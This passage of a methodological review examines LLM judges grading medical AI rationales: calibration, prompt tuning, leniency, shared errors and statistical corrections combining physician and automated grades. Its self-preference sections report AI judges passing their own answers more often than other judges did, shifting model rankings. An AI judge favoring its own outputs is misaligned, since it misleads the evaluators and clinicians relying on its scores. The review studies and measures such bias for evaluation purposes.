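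Calibration also compresses the scale. The lowest corrected score in the example is 2.2, even though physicians may have given some of those ten rationales a 1. In the companion paper, the gap between the best and worst models on the main composite score shrank from 0.48 to 0.25 points. Before calibration, 10% to 18% of each model's cases scored below 2. Afterwards, at most 2% of any model's cases scored below 2.5. The specialists had given a safety score of 1 or 2 to about 29% of the diagnoses used for calibration. These percentages come from different sets of models and aren't fully comparable, but the difference is large enough to make calibrated scores a poor basis for a safety alarm. A hospital that wants a safety alarm should set its threshold on the uncalibrated scores.

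An alternative is quantile matching, which *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) adapts for LLM judges. It lines up the judge's scores with the physicians' by rank, so a rationale in the bottom tenth of the judge's scores receives a score from the bottom tenth of the physicians'. This preserves the physicians' share of low scores, but the average error on individual rationales is larger when the judge has ranked them badly.

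### AI Consilium: a separate instruction for each criterion

Bokov and colleagues adjusted their judge's instructions before it graded anything. The judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that had come closest to the physicians' share of criteria met in *MAM-AI*. It grades one criterion at a time on a scale from 0 to 3. Each criterion has a fixed definition and an adjustable instruction of up to 800 characters.

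Six physicians supplied the ratings. The researchers used 80 of the 110 reserved cases to develop the instructions and the other 30 to check them. For each criterion, they started with two candidate instructions and had GPT-OSS-120B write 25 variations. The judge graded the development reports with each version, and the researchers kept the one whose scores were closest to the physicians'. Because they treated each criterion separately, an improvement in one could not hide a decline in another.

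On the cases reserved for checking, the mean absolute error was 0.86 points without additional instructions, 0.90 with the first candidate instructions, and 0.78 with the selected ones. The table shows the error for each of the eight criteria that describe a report's quality. The last column is the gap between the average scores of the first- and last-ranked models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Qwen3-Next-80B, for structured reports on the 190 test cases.

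| Criterion | Error, first instruction | Error, selected instruction | Gap between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual grounding | 1.22 | 0.63 | 1.27 |
| Setting priorities | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Use of data | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Coherence of reasoning | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Differential diagnosis | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Final conclusion | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.57 |
| Management plan | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
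| Safety | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.28 |

The judge improved most at checking facts and assessing the plan. It did not improve on coherence, the criterion closest to measuring whether a rationale is sound, and it got slightly worse on safety.

An error of 1.67 for the final conclusion is very large on this scale, since a grader who gave every report 1.5 could never be off by more than 1.5. One possible reason is that the judge and the physicians were grading different things. For this criterion, the judge received the published diagnosis and had to consider whether the report agreed with it. The physicians were told to assess whether the conclusion was clear, appropriate and well supported, so they may have given a good score to a reasonable conclusion that turned out to be wrong.

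All of these errors probably rest on very few ratings. To four decimal places, they match the fractions that nine, six or three ratings per criterion would produce if the judge graded each item three times. That suggests the check used about three cases instead of the planned 30. The rise in the safety error, for example, would amount to two of the judge's 27 scores being one point further off. Bokov and colleagues acknowledge that the physician-rated sample was limited. With so few ratings, the fall in overall error from 0.86 to 0.78 is not good evidence that the new instructions helped.

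### Ranking models and grading one rationale

For six of the eight criteria, the judge's error is larger than the gap between the best and worst models. That does not by itself make the ranking wrong, because the error applies to one score and the gap is between averages over 190 cases. What matters is the kind of error:

judge's score − physicians' score = general bias + bias toward the model + random error

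General bias is the same for every model, so it doesn't change the ranking, and calibration can remove it. Random errors mostly cancel out in a model's average, and the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. Bias toward a particular model does not shrink. If a judge gives one model's reports an extra 0.2 points because of their style, that model's average will be 0.2 points too high however many cases the average includes.

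Suppose the 0.89 error for coherence were entirely random. Its standard deviation would be about 1.1 points, which gives:

| Cases | Random error in a model's average | Bias toward the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 190 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

Over 190 cases, the random error in the difference between two models would be about 0.11 points. The gap between the first- and last-ranked models is 0.47, more than four times that error, so chance would not explain it. But GPT-5.6-Sol leads GPT-OSS-120B on coherence by only 0.06, which chance could easily produce.

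Bias toward particular models is harder to rule out in AI Consilium. Physicians rated reports from a combination of four open models, and the judge then ranked eight models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, whose reports no physician had rated. GPT-OSS-120B also graded its own reports and placed itself second. It led fourth place by 0.05 points overall, so a slight self-preference would explain its position. The winner is also from OpenAI, but it led the best model from another company by 0.25 points. VALID's test suggests that same-company preference is usually much smaller, although that test used other judges and a different scale.

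VALID directly compared the jury's ranking of Rouillard and colleagues' eight systems with the panel's ranking, and Kendall's tau was about 0.8. This means that about three of the 28 pairs of systems were in the opposite order. Some of the systems that swapped places had almost equal scores, and the panel's order was uncertain because it had scored no more than 54 answers from any one system.

The two studies support using a calibrated jury to separate models that are clearly far apart, as long as physicians have graded some of each model's output to check for bias. Only VALID provides direct evidence for this, because AI Consilium never compared its ranking with one by physicians. Neither study justifies treating a difference of a few hundredths of a point as a real difference in quality.

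Errors that average out over many rationales remain in the score of a single one. VALID's calibrated reasoning scores were typically about one point off on a scale from 1 to 5, and AI Consilium's coherence scores were 0.89 off on a scale from 0 to 3. If a hospital releases only rationales that score 4 or more, physicians could easily give a 3 or a 5 to a rationale with a calibrated score of 3.8. Part of the error comes from the physicians' own scores, but VALID has too few answers with a second human score to show how much.

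## Where automated graders depart from physicians

Some errors by automated graders are systematic, so they do not average out. A grader may repeatedly pass one kind of bad answer, favor its own answers, or give a verdict where a physician would decline to. Researchers have to test for each pattern separately, because an overall agreement figure can mask all of them.

### Leniency about missing information

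*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether judges notice overconfidence. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in each of 50 HealthBench conversations and had four models answer what was left. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge that information was missing, express uncertainty or ask a clarifying question. In one case, a user who had given birth six weeks earlier wanted a three-month plan for mild depression. GPT-5.5 wrote the whole plan without stating what other information it needed.

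The same four models then judged all 200 answers. Afrasyab, a physician, and two independent clinicians graded 50 of them without seeing the judges' verdicts or knowing which model had written each answer. One independent clinician passed 26 answers and the other passed 35, while the judges passed between 33 and 42.

| Grader | False-lenient, against stricter clinician | False-strict | False-lenient, against other clinician | False-strict |
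|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| More lenient clinician | 11 | 2 | – | – |

GPT-5.5 passed 17 of the 24 answers that the stricter clinician failed. The second clinician passed 11 of the same 24 (last row, calculated from the clinicians' pass counts and their 74% agreement), so Gemini and Grok were about as lenient as another clinician would have been. Only GPT-5.5 was significantly more lenient than both.

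Afrasyab suggests that the clinicians may have followed different but defensible policies, one of asking before advising and the other of giving conditional advice while admitting uncertainty. If so, no judge could match both clinicians.

The automatic deletions also produced some odd questions. By Afrasyab's own audit, 14 of the 33 distinct messages behind the 50 answers were still answerable, and seven asked for something like a rewrite, for which uncertainty was irrelevant. These messages do not explain the judges' leniency, which was greater on the 28 answers where clinical information really was missing. On those, the judges' average pass rate was 29 percentage points above the human majority's, compared with 21 points on all 50.

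Adding judges did not help unless the voting rule also became stricter. When two votes out of four were enough to pass an answer, the panel made 16 false-lenient errors and one false-strict error against the stricter clinician, almost the same as GPT-5.5 alone. Requiring all four votes cut the false-lenient errors to eight, but Grok alone had made only nine. Against the more lenient clinician, the unanimous rule made nine false-strict errors, so this rule seems mostly to have raised the pass mark. The stricter clinician failed eight of the 31 answers that all four judges passed, and no voting rule could have corrected those errors.

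### Why other judges are too strict

VALID's jury erred in the other direction, scoring about a point below the physicians. One likely reason is that its jurors had an expert reference, which can lead a judge to mark down reasonable alternatives. Afrasyab's judges had no reference, and their criterion listed three ways to pass, so a single hedging phrase could be enough to pass. A physician might also ask whether the model was uncertain about the right thing. The MedThink-Bench results fit this explanation, since the same judge gave inflated scores until it received the experts' steps.

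How far automated judges depart from physicians also depends on the task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared eight automated judges with physicians on five clinical tasks. On one set of diagnostic cases, GPT-5 gave an average score of 59%, while physicians gave 74%. On published NEJM cases, GPT-5 gave the highest scores of the three commercial judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the physicians' 74% on the first set but gave lower scores than they did on the NEJM cases.

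A judge's leniency therefore varies by task, so a correction fit on one task may be wrong for the next. Gemini would need no correction on the first set and an upward one on the second. The best commercial judge on a task could agree with physicians as well as they agreed with each other. On one set of teaching cases, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 82% agreement with physicians, who reached 77% with each other. But no model matched the physicians' agreement with each other on all five tasks.

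### Good agreement on one criterion, poor agreement on another

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports one of the most favorable results for automated grading. Its automated grader, the CEC Agent, judged 159 answers one criterion at a time, giving 1,296 verdicts. Its kappa with the majority vote of three physicians was 0.86. When each physician was compared with the other two, with a fourth settling disagreements between those two, the average kappa was 0.81.

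However, agreement varied with the stage of reasoning. The physicians agreed least about how an answer applied its evidence, with individual kappas from 0.48 to 0.69. A high overall figure can therefore come largely from criteria that are easier to judge. All 159 answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the check can't show whether the grader treats different models equally.

Bokov and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies with less favorable results. Williams and colleagues tested five judges, and the best matched clinicians on only some of 11 criteria. Shi and colleagues compared more than 400 physicians with matched AI graders and found that their grades differed. Without knowing the sizes of these differences, we can conclude mainly that agreement on one criterion does not guarantee agreement on another.

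In *SycoEval-EM*, the automated jury accurately judged whether the model gave in, but was lenient about how the model held out. The jury never used the "avoidance" label, so it classified every conversation in which the model held out as appropriate refusal. It put 55.8% of all conversations in that category, while the two clinicians put 49.5% and 44.2% there.

AI graders may also overlook language errors that physicians treat as signs of ignorance. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), human graders usually took marks off for medical terms that do not exist, while AI graders usually did not. An AI grader can probably infer the intended meaning of an invented term and grade that instead. The finding comes from a preliminary review of disagreements, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

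A score for reasoning can even move in the opposite direction from accuracy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Individual*, had GPT-4o-mini grade the notes that AI systems wrote after simulated outpatient consultations, and checked the judge with a small human evaluation. For clinical reasoning they used IDEA, the predecessor of R-IDEA. Two of the systems ran on the same underlying model:

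| System | Reasoning score | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| MDAgents | 68 | 26% |
| MedAgents | 60 | 39% |

MDAgents may have argued well for wrong diagnoses, or the judge may have rewarded notes that only looked well argued. Physicians would have to read the notes to find out. The judge also scored how well each system arranged the conversation, but all 19 systems averaged between 3.88 and 4.04, so those scores are almost no help in telling which system is better.

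### Verdicts where a physician would abstain

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) let graders mark an answer "correct" or "incorrect", or abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge it. The benchmark, MedQADE, has 3,800 questions from German medical flashcards, each a sentence with one blank. Five models filled in the blanks, and ten physicians and nine LLM judges graded the 19,000 answers. Each answer is only a word or a short term, so the results apply only indirectly to rationales.

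The best automated grader, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus with a kappa of 0.69, compared with 0.71 for a typical physician and the consensus of the other nine. The comparison slightly favors the physicians, because it leaves out answers that a grader declined to judge, and physicians declined more often.

The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges closest to the physicians, never abstained. Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most 0.51% of answers.

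This may be partly because most of the judges ran at a setting that makes a model output its most probable label. If "correct" has a probability of 40%, "incorrect" 35% and "abstain" 25%, the judge answers "correct", and the verdict doesn't show how close the decision was.

More abstentions would not necessarily be better. The two judges that abstained most, Gemma 3 4B (6.4%) and Qwen3-4B (4.2%), also agreed least with the physicians, and Qwen abstained slightly less on the hardest questions than on the easiest. An abstention is useful if the judge would otherwise have graded the answer wrongly, but Philipp and colleagues did not test whether this was true of the judges' abstentions. A model with broad training may also have less reason to abstain than a neurologist grading a question about skin disease. Still, if a judge never abstains, it gives physicians no list of answers to check.

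### Self-preference

Five of the nine judges had also written the answers, so Philipp and colleagues could test for self-preference. They compared how often each model passed its own answers with how often, on average, judges from other model families passed them. Four of the five models passed their own answers more often, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. Qwen3-4B passed its own less often, by 4.4 points. In five of six comparisons, judges also favored answers from another model in their family, by 4.0 to 11.5 points.

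These gaps combine self-preference with general leniency, because a judge that is more lenient than others toward all answers will also pass more of its own. Afrasyab separated the two. GPT-5.5 passed 86% of its own answers, while the other three judges passed 70% of them on average, a gap of 16 points. But GPT-5.5 was also more lenient than the other judges toward other models' answers. That leniency accounted for nearly a third of the gap, and subtracting it left 11 points.

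For GPT-5.5 alone, the remaining preference was not statistically significant. Across all four judges, the association was positive (p = 0.04). The test compared the real pairing of judges with their own models against all 24 possible pairings, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/24, or about 0.04.

Even a moderate preference for its own answers can change a model's ranking. GPT-5.5's answers failed 14% of the time when it was the only judge, which put it second of the four models, but 30% of the time when the other three were the judges, which put it third. Dropping any one judge from the full panel left the order unchanged. It is safest not to use a model as the sole judge in a comparison that includes its own answers. VALID found only a very small same-company preference, so the size of the problem varies between judges and tasks.

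When a model marks its own wrong answer to a German flashcard as correct, it may be repeating the mistake it made when answering, even though the grading prompt includes the flashcard's answer. Researchers often attribute self-preference to style, but that is a less likely explanation here because a judge can hardly recognize its own style in a one-word answer.

### Errors that the judge shares with the model

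A judge model can repeat another model's mistakes as well as its own if both were trained on similar data. Li and colleagues call this the shared ignorance problem in their MedJUDGE review.

Suppose a model writes 100 rationales, and physicians find 80 sound and 20 flawed. Ten of the flawed ones contain slips, such as citing an antibiotic that isn't in the case. The other ten rest on the false premise that a fast pulse and low oxygen are evidence against a blood clot in the lung. One automated judge is related to the model and accepts that premise, while another is unrelated and does not.

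| | Related judge | Unrelated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sound rationales passed | 78 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Slips caught | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| False beliefs caught | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Agreement with physicians | 86% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The related judge has higher agreement and the same kappa, but it misses every rationale that rests on the false belief. A researcher choosing between the judges by these statistics would probably choose the related one. The physicians' grades reveal this failure only to someone who sorts the errors by type.

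If the shared gap concerns something rare, the sample that physicians grade may contain no examples of it. When 1% of rationales have the error, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of including none.

The MedJUDGE review estimates how much shared errors weaken a jury. If three judges are each wrong with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or three of them are:

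P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 0.15, this gives 6.1%. (The review prints 5.7%, which leaves out the p³.) If the judges' errors have a correlation of r, the review uses this approximation:

P with shared errors = P + r × (p − P)

If the judges' errors are correlated at r = 0.6, the majority vote of three judges is wrong 11.4% of the time. Using three judges then costs three times as much as using one but removes only about a quarter of the errors.

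The value of 0.6 has less support than the formula. It comes from a finding that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This rate is not a correlation between errors, and it does not apply to pass-or-fail grading, where two judges that are both wrong always agree. The calculation therefore shows the direction of the effect but not its size for any real jury.

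When each judge checks something different, such as the facts, the logic or the safety of a rationale, correlated errors reduce the proportion of rationales that receive at least one wrong verdict. If three judges are each wrong 15% of the time and their errors are independent, that proportion is 39%. At a correlation of r = 0.6, the review's formula gives 19%, because the errors more often fall on the same rationales. This contradicts the review's statement that correlated errors raise the proportion.

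The usual remedy is to choose a judge from another model family. This should help with gaps specific to one family. But in Afrasyab's results, four judges from four companies agreed more with one another (kappa 0.65) than any of them did with the clinician majority (0.20 to 0.43). This suggests that a more diverse panel of current models would not have solved the problem, whether the judges lacked the same knowledge or applied the same low standard.

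### What the reviews' pooled figures leave out

Few researchers test for any of these patterns. Of the 49 studies in the MedJUDGE review, 36 (73.5%) reported no test for bias. Two tested for self-preference, one for a preference for long answers, and none for whether the judge distinguishes minor errors from life-threatening ones. The usual safeguard is a comparison with physicians, but the median study that involved humans had only three. In 27 of the 49 studies, every judge came from OpenAI's GPT family.

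In one passage, the MedJUDGE review puts judges' agreement with physicians on diagnostic reasoning at 0.47 to 0.90. In another, it puts agreement on complex reasoning at 0.47 to 0.71. The passages may cover different sets of studies, but the review does not explain the difference. The second range seems to run from MedHELM's intraclass correlation of 0.47 to HealthBench's macro-F1 of 0.706, which are different measures. Random guessing gives an intraclass correlation of about 0 but a macro-F1 of up to about 0.5, so a macro-F1 of 0.71 does not necessarily mean better agreement than an intraclass correlation of 0.47.

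The larger review of 134 studies, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, keeps its measures apart. Li and colleagues, a different group, report these results:

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement with experts | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with experts' scores | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

The median agreement of 0.83 for LLM judges comes from 13 studies that had little in common, so it doesn't establish how well such judges grade in general. The study with the highest agreement had judges score multiple-choice questions based on medical guidelines, and the study with the lowest had a judge decide how closely biomedical terms matched. Neither task is much like grading a diagnostic argument.

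The measured agreement between an automated judge and experts can depend as much on how the experts' grades are combined as on the judge itself. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Agreeing with at least one expert is very easy. If three experts grade rationales as pass or fail and split on half of them, either verdict on that half matches at least one expert. A judge that tossed a coin would therefore agree with at least one expert 75% of the time and with the majority 50% of the time.

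Small changes to the material can also reduce agreement. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its kappa with human graders was 0.78 for the original concepts and 0.24 for altered ones. A median over studies that mostly used unaltered material would not predict how a judge handles a subtly wrong rationale. Li and colleagues rightly chose not to combine the results into one estimate, because the measures capture different things and the studies differ in task, judge, rubric and reference. The same objections apply to the median of 0.83.

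### The MedJUDGE proposals

The smaller review proposes a set of requirements that become stricter with the risk to patients. It divides uses of LLM judges into three tiers and sets a maximum error rate for the whole grading system in each:

- **Tier A**, below 30%: research and teaching, where errors do not directly affect patients.
- **Tier B**, below 10%: clinical support, where a person must verify the output before anyone uses it.
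- **Tier C**, below 5%: uses that may directly inform a patient's care, including the evaluation of diagnostic reasoning.

In every tier, the judge must first pass three tests. Its scores should vary by less than 5% when researchers reorder the answers or change the format of the scale, and their correlation with answer length should be below 0.2. Higher tiers add tests for demographic bias, self-preference and other problems, and use judges from several model families. To decide how many physicians are enough, researchers keep adding them until one more changes the agreement statistic by less than 0.05. After deployment, staff regularly rerun a fixed set of cases with known answers and investigate if the results shift by more than 5%.

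The review describes its cut-offs as starting points that still need testing, and at least one of them rests on a mistake. The review bases its 30% limit on HealthBench, where the macro-F1 between physicians was at most 0.73, and infers that physicians disagree about 27% of the time. But subtracting macro-F1 from 1 does not give the rate of disagreement. The pass-or-fail table near the start of this reference has a macro-F1 of 0.72, yet its two graders disagree on only 10% of rationales.

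The 5% limit for Tier C is hard to meet. By the review's formulas, a jury of three judges that are each wrong 15% of the time would exceed it even if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, each judge's error rate would have to be about 7% to meet the limit. Measuring an error rate that low also requires reliable reference grades, which are hard to get when physicians disagree with each other.

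One of the proposed tests avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on agreement. Researchers give the judge cases with known errors, from trivial to life-threatening, and check whether its scores reflect how serious the errors are. Farrow and colleagues did something similar when they had a model insert errors into medical answers. But a model can deliberately insert only errors it can identify, so physicians would have to write any errors meant to expose a gap that the models share.

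## Combining a few physician grades with many automated ones

An automated judge with known faults can still help assess a model's rationales if its errors are measured. In the usual design, the judge grades every rationale and physicians also grade a random sample. Researchers compare the judge's average with the physicians' average on that sample, then correct the judge's overall average by the difference. The result estimates the average physicians would have given if they had graded every rationale, so it also reflects any mistakes they would have made.

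### Two ways to correct the average

Suppose a judge grades 3,200 rationales as pass or fail. Physicians also grade 200 of them, chosen at random, which leaves 3,000 with only the judge's verdict. The physicians would pass 70% of all the rationales. The judge is false-lenient on 15% of all the rationales and false-strict on 4%. If the sample mirrors these rates exactly, it looks like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
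|---|---|---|---|
| Physician passes | 132 | 8 | 140 |
| Physician fails | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

The judge passes 81% of the rationales, which is 11 percentage points too many.

The older correction comes from medical testing. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges:

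θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

- θ is the pass rate the physicians would give.
- p is the judge's pass rate on the 3,000 rationales that only it graded, here 0.81.
- q₁ is the share of physician-passed rationales that the judge also passes, 132/140 = 0.943.
- q₀ is the share of physician-failed rationales that the judge also fails, 30/60 = 0.50.

The judge's pass rate, p, is the share of rationales that are good and rightly passed, q₁θ, plus the share that are bad and wrongly passed, (1 − q₀)(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives the correction formula, which here gives θ = 0.31 / 0.443 = 0.70.

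Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced for machine-learning predictions in general, needs no error rates. It subtracts the judge's average error on the sample:

θ = p − (pₛ − yₛ)

Here pₛ is the judge's pass rate on the 200 sampled rationales and yₛ is the physicians' pass rate on the same 200. The formula gives 0.81 − (0.81 − 0.70) = 0.70. The method also works for rubric points, with average scores in place of pass rates.

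### What the 200 grades are worth

Both corrections remove the bias, but a real sample will not mirror the true rates exactly, so the corrected figure will be somewhat off. Its variance measures how much it would change from one random sample to another. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formulas. With n = 3,000 rationales graded only by the judge, m = 200 graded by both, a false-lenient share a = 0.15 and a false-strict share b = 0.04:

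Physicians' sample alone: θ(1 − θ) / m = 0.21 / 200 = 0.00105

Prediction-powered: p(1 − p) / n + (a + b − (a − b)²) / m = 0.00005 + 0.00089 = 0.00094

Rogan-Gladen: [p(1 − p) / n + ((1 − θ)q₀(1 − q₀) + θq₁(1 − q₁)) / m] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)² = 0.00061 / 0.196 = 0.00314

Without an automated judge, physicians would have to grade about 223 rationales (0.21 / 0.00094) to get a variance of 0.00094. The 3,000 automated verdicts therefore save only 23 physician grades. The 95% margin of error shrinks from 6.4 percentage points to 6.0.

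A judge that is false-lenient on 4% and false-strict on 1% is far more useful:

| Method | Variance, 15% and 4% | Grades' worth | Variance, 4% and 1% | Grades' worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 0.00105 | 200 | 0.00105 | 200 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.00314 | 67 | 0.00040 | 529 |
| Prediction-powered | 0.00094 | 223 | 0.00031 | 675 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.00079 | 267 | 0.00029 | 729 |

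With the weaker judge, Rogan-Gladen is worse than ignoring the judge. That judge gives a failing grade to only half of the bad rationales, so q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small, and dividing by its square multiplies the variance by five. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of the same instability.

The Rogan-Gladen formula can also give impossible answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to correct estimates of how often recommendation systems invent titles. For one catalog, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of AI agents' transactions in which the judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. For that batch, the formula estimates a defect rate of zero or less. Prediction-powered inference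 avoids this problem because, when a judge passes everything, the correction cancels the judge's contribution and the estimate equals the physicians' own pass rate.

Using the judge's figure uncorrected would be worse still. It is 11 points too high, but its margin of error of only 1.4 points would make it look precise.

### Tuning the correction

The last row of the table uses PPI++, which Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic added later in 2023. It starts from the physicians' pass rate and adds only part of the judge's information:

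θ = yₛ + λ(p − pₛ)

Setting λ = 1 gives the simple version, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best λ is 0.57 for the weaker judge and 0.85 for the better one. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that a suitable λ, unlike the simple version, guarantees a variance no larger than that of the human grades alone. For pass-or-fail grades, Chen and colleagues show that the tuned version has the lowest possible variance in large samples. Researchers have to estimate λ, so the gain in a small sample is a little less than the table shows.

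Putting the best λ into the variance formula shows what determines the saving:

worth of m physician grades = m / (1 − r² × n / (n + m))

Here r is the correlation between the judge's and the physicians' verdicts on individual rationales. It is 0.52 for the weaker judge and 0.88 for the better one.

The formula does not include the judge's average error. Suppose a third judge is false-lenient on 10% of rationales and false-strict on another 10%. Its average is right, yet with the simple correction the 200 physician grades are only as precise as 196 would be without the judge, and with tuning as precise as 269, about the same as for the judge that is 11 points too lenient. A constant bias is easy to subtract, but averaging out disagreement about which rationales are good takes physician grades.

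The same applies to VALID, where calibration removed the jury's offset but left its rank correlation with the panel's reasoning scores at 0.63. If the ordinary correlation is similar, r² is about 0.40. Even with unlimited jury scores, each physician score would then give as much precision as at most 1 / (1 − 0.40), or about 1.7, physician scores used alone. A study with scores like VALID's could therefore cut its physician grading by up to about 40%.

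### Training the judge on physicians' scores

Larger savings require a judge that agrees with physicians more often on individual rationales. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* describes one attempt, a judge called PrecepTron. Its developers added a small set of weights to the open model Qwen3-32B and trained them on physicians' scores, using 2 to 46 cases per task. On the 19-point rubric from the Goh trial, training on 93 scored responses to two cases raised agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%. Agreement rose on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. Putting scored examples in the prompt instead raised agreement on some tasks and lowered it on others.

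Training is not always better than choosing a different judge. On the same 19-point rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 68% without any training.

Physician grades used to train an automated judge cannot also be used to correct it. A trained model usually fits its training examples better than new ones, so the error measured on those examples would be too small. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the predictions come from a model built independently of the correction sample. PrecepTron's developers tested it on separate cases, then used it to rescore five published studies without new physician grading, and it reproduced the studies' main findings. Applying it to a new model's answers is riskier, because no physician has checked how accurately it grades them.

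Other medical studies use physicians' grades only to report their agreement with automated grades. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which tests a system that writes reports on rare diseases, five clinicians each reviewed six hospital cases. The automated score for clinical coherence was within two points of the clinician's, on a ten-point scale, in 24 of 30 assessments. The paper concludes that this supports using its automated judges for large-scale comparisons. But the assessments covered only ten cases, and even if they were independent, 24 out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate from 63% to 90%. An agreement rate also doesn't show whether the judge scores too high or too low, so readers can't use it to correct the results.

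### Rules for the sample

**The sample of cases that physicians grade must be random.** Suppose half of the cases are routine and half are difficult, and the first judge's pass rate is 2 points too high on routine cases and 20 points too high on difficult ones. If physicians grade only routine cases because they are quicker, the correction is 2 points instead of 11, and the corrected pass rate is 79%. Grading more routine cases would narrow the confidence interval but leave the error in place.

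Researchers should also sample patients, not just rationales. If five models wrote rationales for the same 40 patients, the 200 grades are not independent, because the judge may make the same error on all five rationales for a patient. The variance formulas assume independence, so they would overstate the precision.

The physician-graded sample must cover every criterion. In AI Consilium, the judge's error varied widely between criteria, so a correction for one criterion can't be used for another. Physicians can grade all the criteria on the same 200 rationales, which saves reading time. Rare problems need a larger sample, because 200 randomly chosen rationales will include only about six examples of a problem that affects 3% of them.

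A correction to automated grades must be estimated on the same task it is applied to. Claude Opus 4.6 gave scores 17 points lower than physicians did on *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, but 4 points higher on the Boston emergency cases. Adding 17 points to its emergency scores would increase the error from 4 points to 21.

**New physician grades are needed when the graded model changes.** Suppose physicians would pass 90% of a better model's rationales. If the first judge still passes 94.3% of good rationales and 50% of bad ones, it passes 89.9% overall, almost the same as the physicians. Subtracting the old 11-point correction would lower the new model's estimate to 79%.

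Rogan-Gladen would give the right answer here because it uses error rates that do not depend on how many rationales are good. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing a sample this way requires the judge to have the same error rates for every model. Self-preference and shared errors both violate that assumption. A developer can test the assumption by holding some models back, as *ClinConsensus* did when it trained a judge on physicians' verdicts about 12 models and checked the judge on 11 others.

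VALID did not meet this rule. Its calibration sample included 23 models, but four of the ten models in the final ranking had no physician scores, including GPT-5.1, which ranked first. Rouillard and colleagues collected the scores during the study, and some of the models appeared only near its end. Their calibration assumes that the jury scores the new models the same way it scored the old ones.

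The sample of physician grades must be new whenever the automated judge changes. A new model version or a rewritten prompt counts as a change, since either can shift the judge's error rates.

Physicians should also grade without seeing the judge's verdict. The labeling form in the study of recommendation systems showed the verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls people's labels toward the judge's.

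### Choosing cases for physicians to review

A random sample is good for estimating an average but inefficient for finding mistakes, because physicians spend most of their time grading sound rationales. Rouillard and colleagues propose using the jury to identify the diagnoses most likely to be wrong and sending those to physicians.

The researchers tried this on the ward doctors' diagnoses. Several models diagnosed each patient, and the jury scored how safe the models' diagnoses would be if the ward's were correct. A low average means the models and the ward disagree in a way that could affect treatment. The researchers chose 161 of the 300 cases the specialist panels reviewed because of this disagreement, and drew the other 139 largely at random.

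The panels disagreed with the ward in 137 of the 300 cases, or 46%. Disagreement became steadily more likely as the jury's score fell, so the score carries useful information. But the 46% covers both groups of cases, so it doesn't show how many more errors the flags found than random selection would have. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* provides some indirect evidence. Measured against the panels' diagnoses, the ward's scores fell more on the flagged cases than nearly every model's did, which suggests that many of the flags pointed to errors by the ward. Calibrating the jury would change little here, because calibration hardly affects the order of the scores.

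In the worked example, the judge fails 570 of the 3,000 rationales that only it graded. If physicians review all 570, they find that 450 really are bad, a yield of 79%. Despite this high yield, they miss another 450 bad rationales among the 2,430 that the judge passed.

Shared errors make this worse, because when a rationale rests on an error the judge also makes, it scores well and no physician reviews it. Lowering the threshold for review would add lower-scoring cases before these. VALID's method similarly doesn't flag a case when the ward and the models make the same mistake. Looking for disagreement among jurors would not help much either, because they tended to make severe errors on the same diagnoses.

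Physicians therefore need to read a random sample of the rationales the judge passed. If they read 200 of the 2,430, they would find about 37 bad ones, which implies between roughly 320 and 580 in the whole group. They would also see what kind of mistake the judge is missing.

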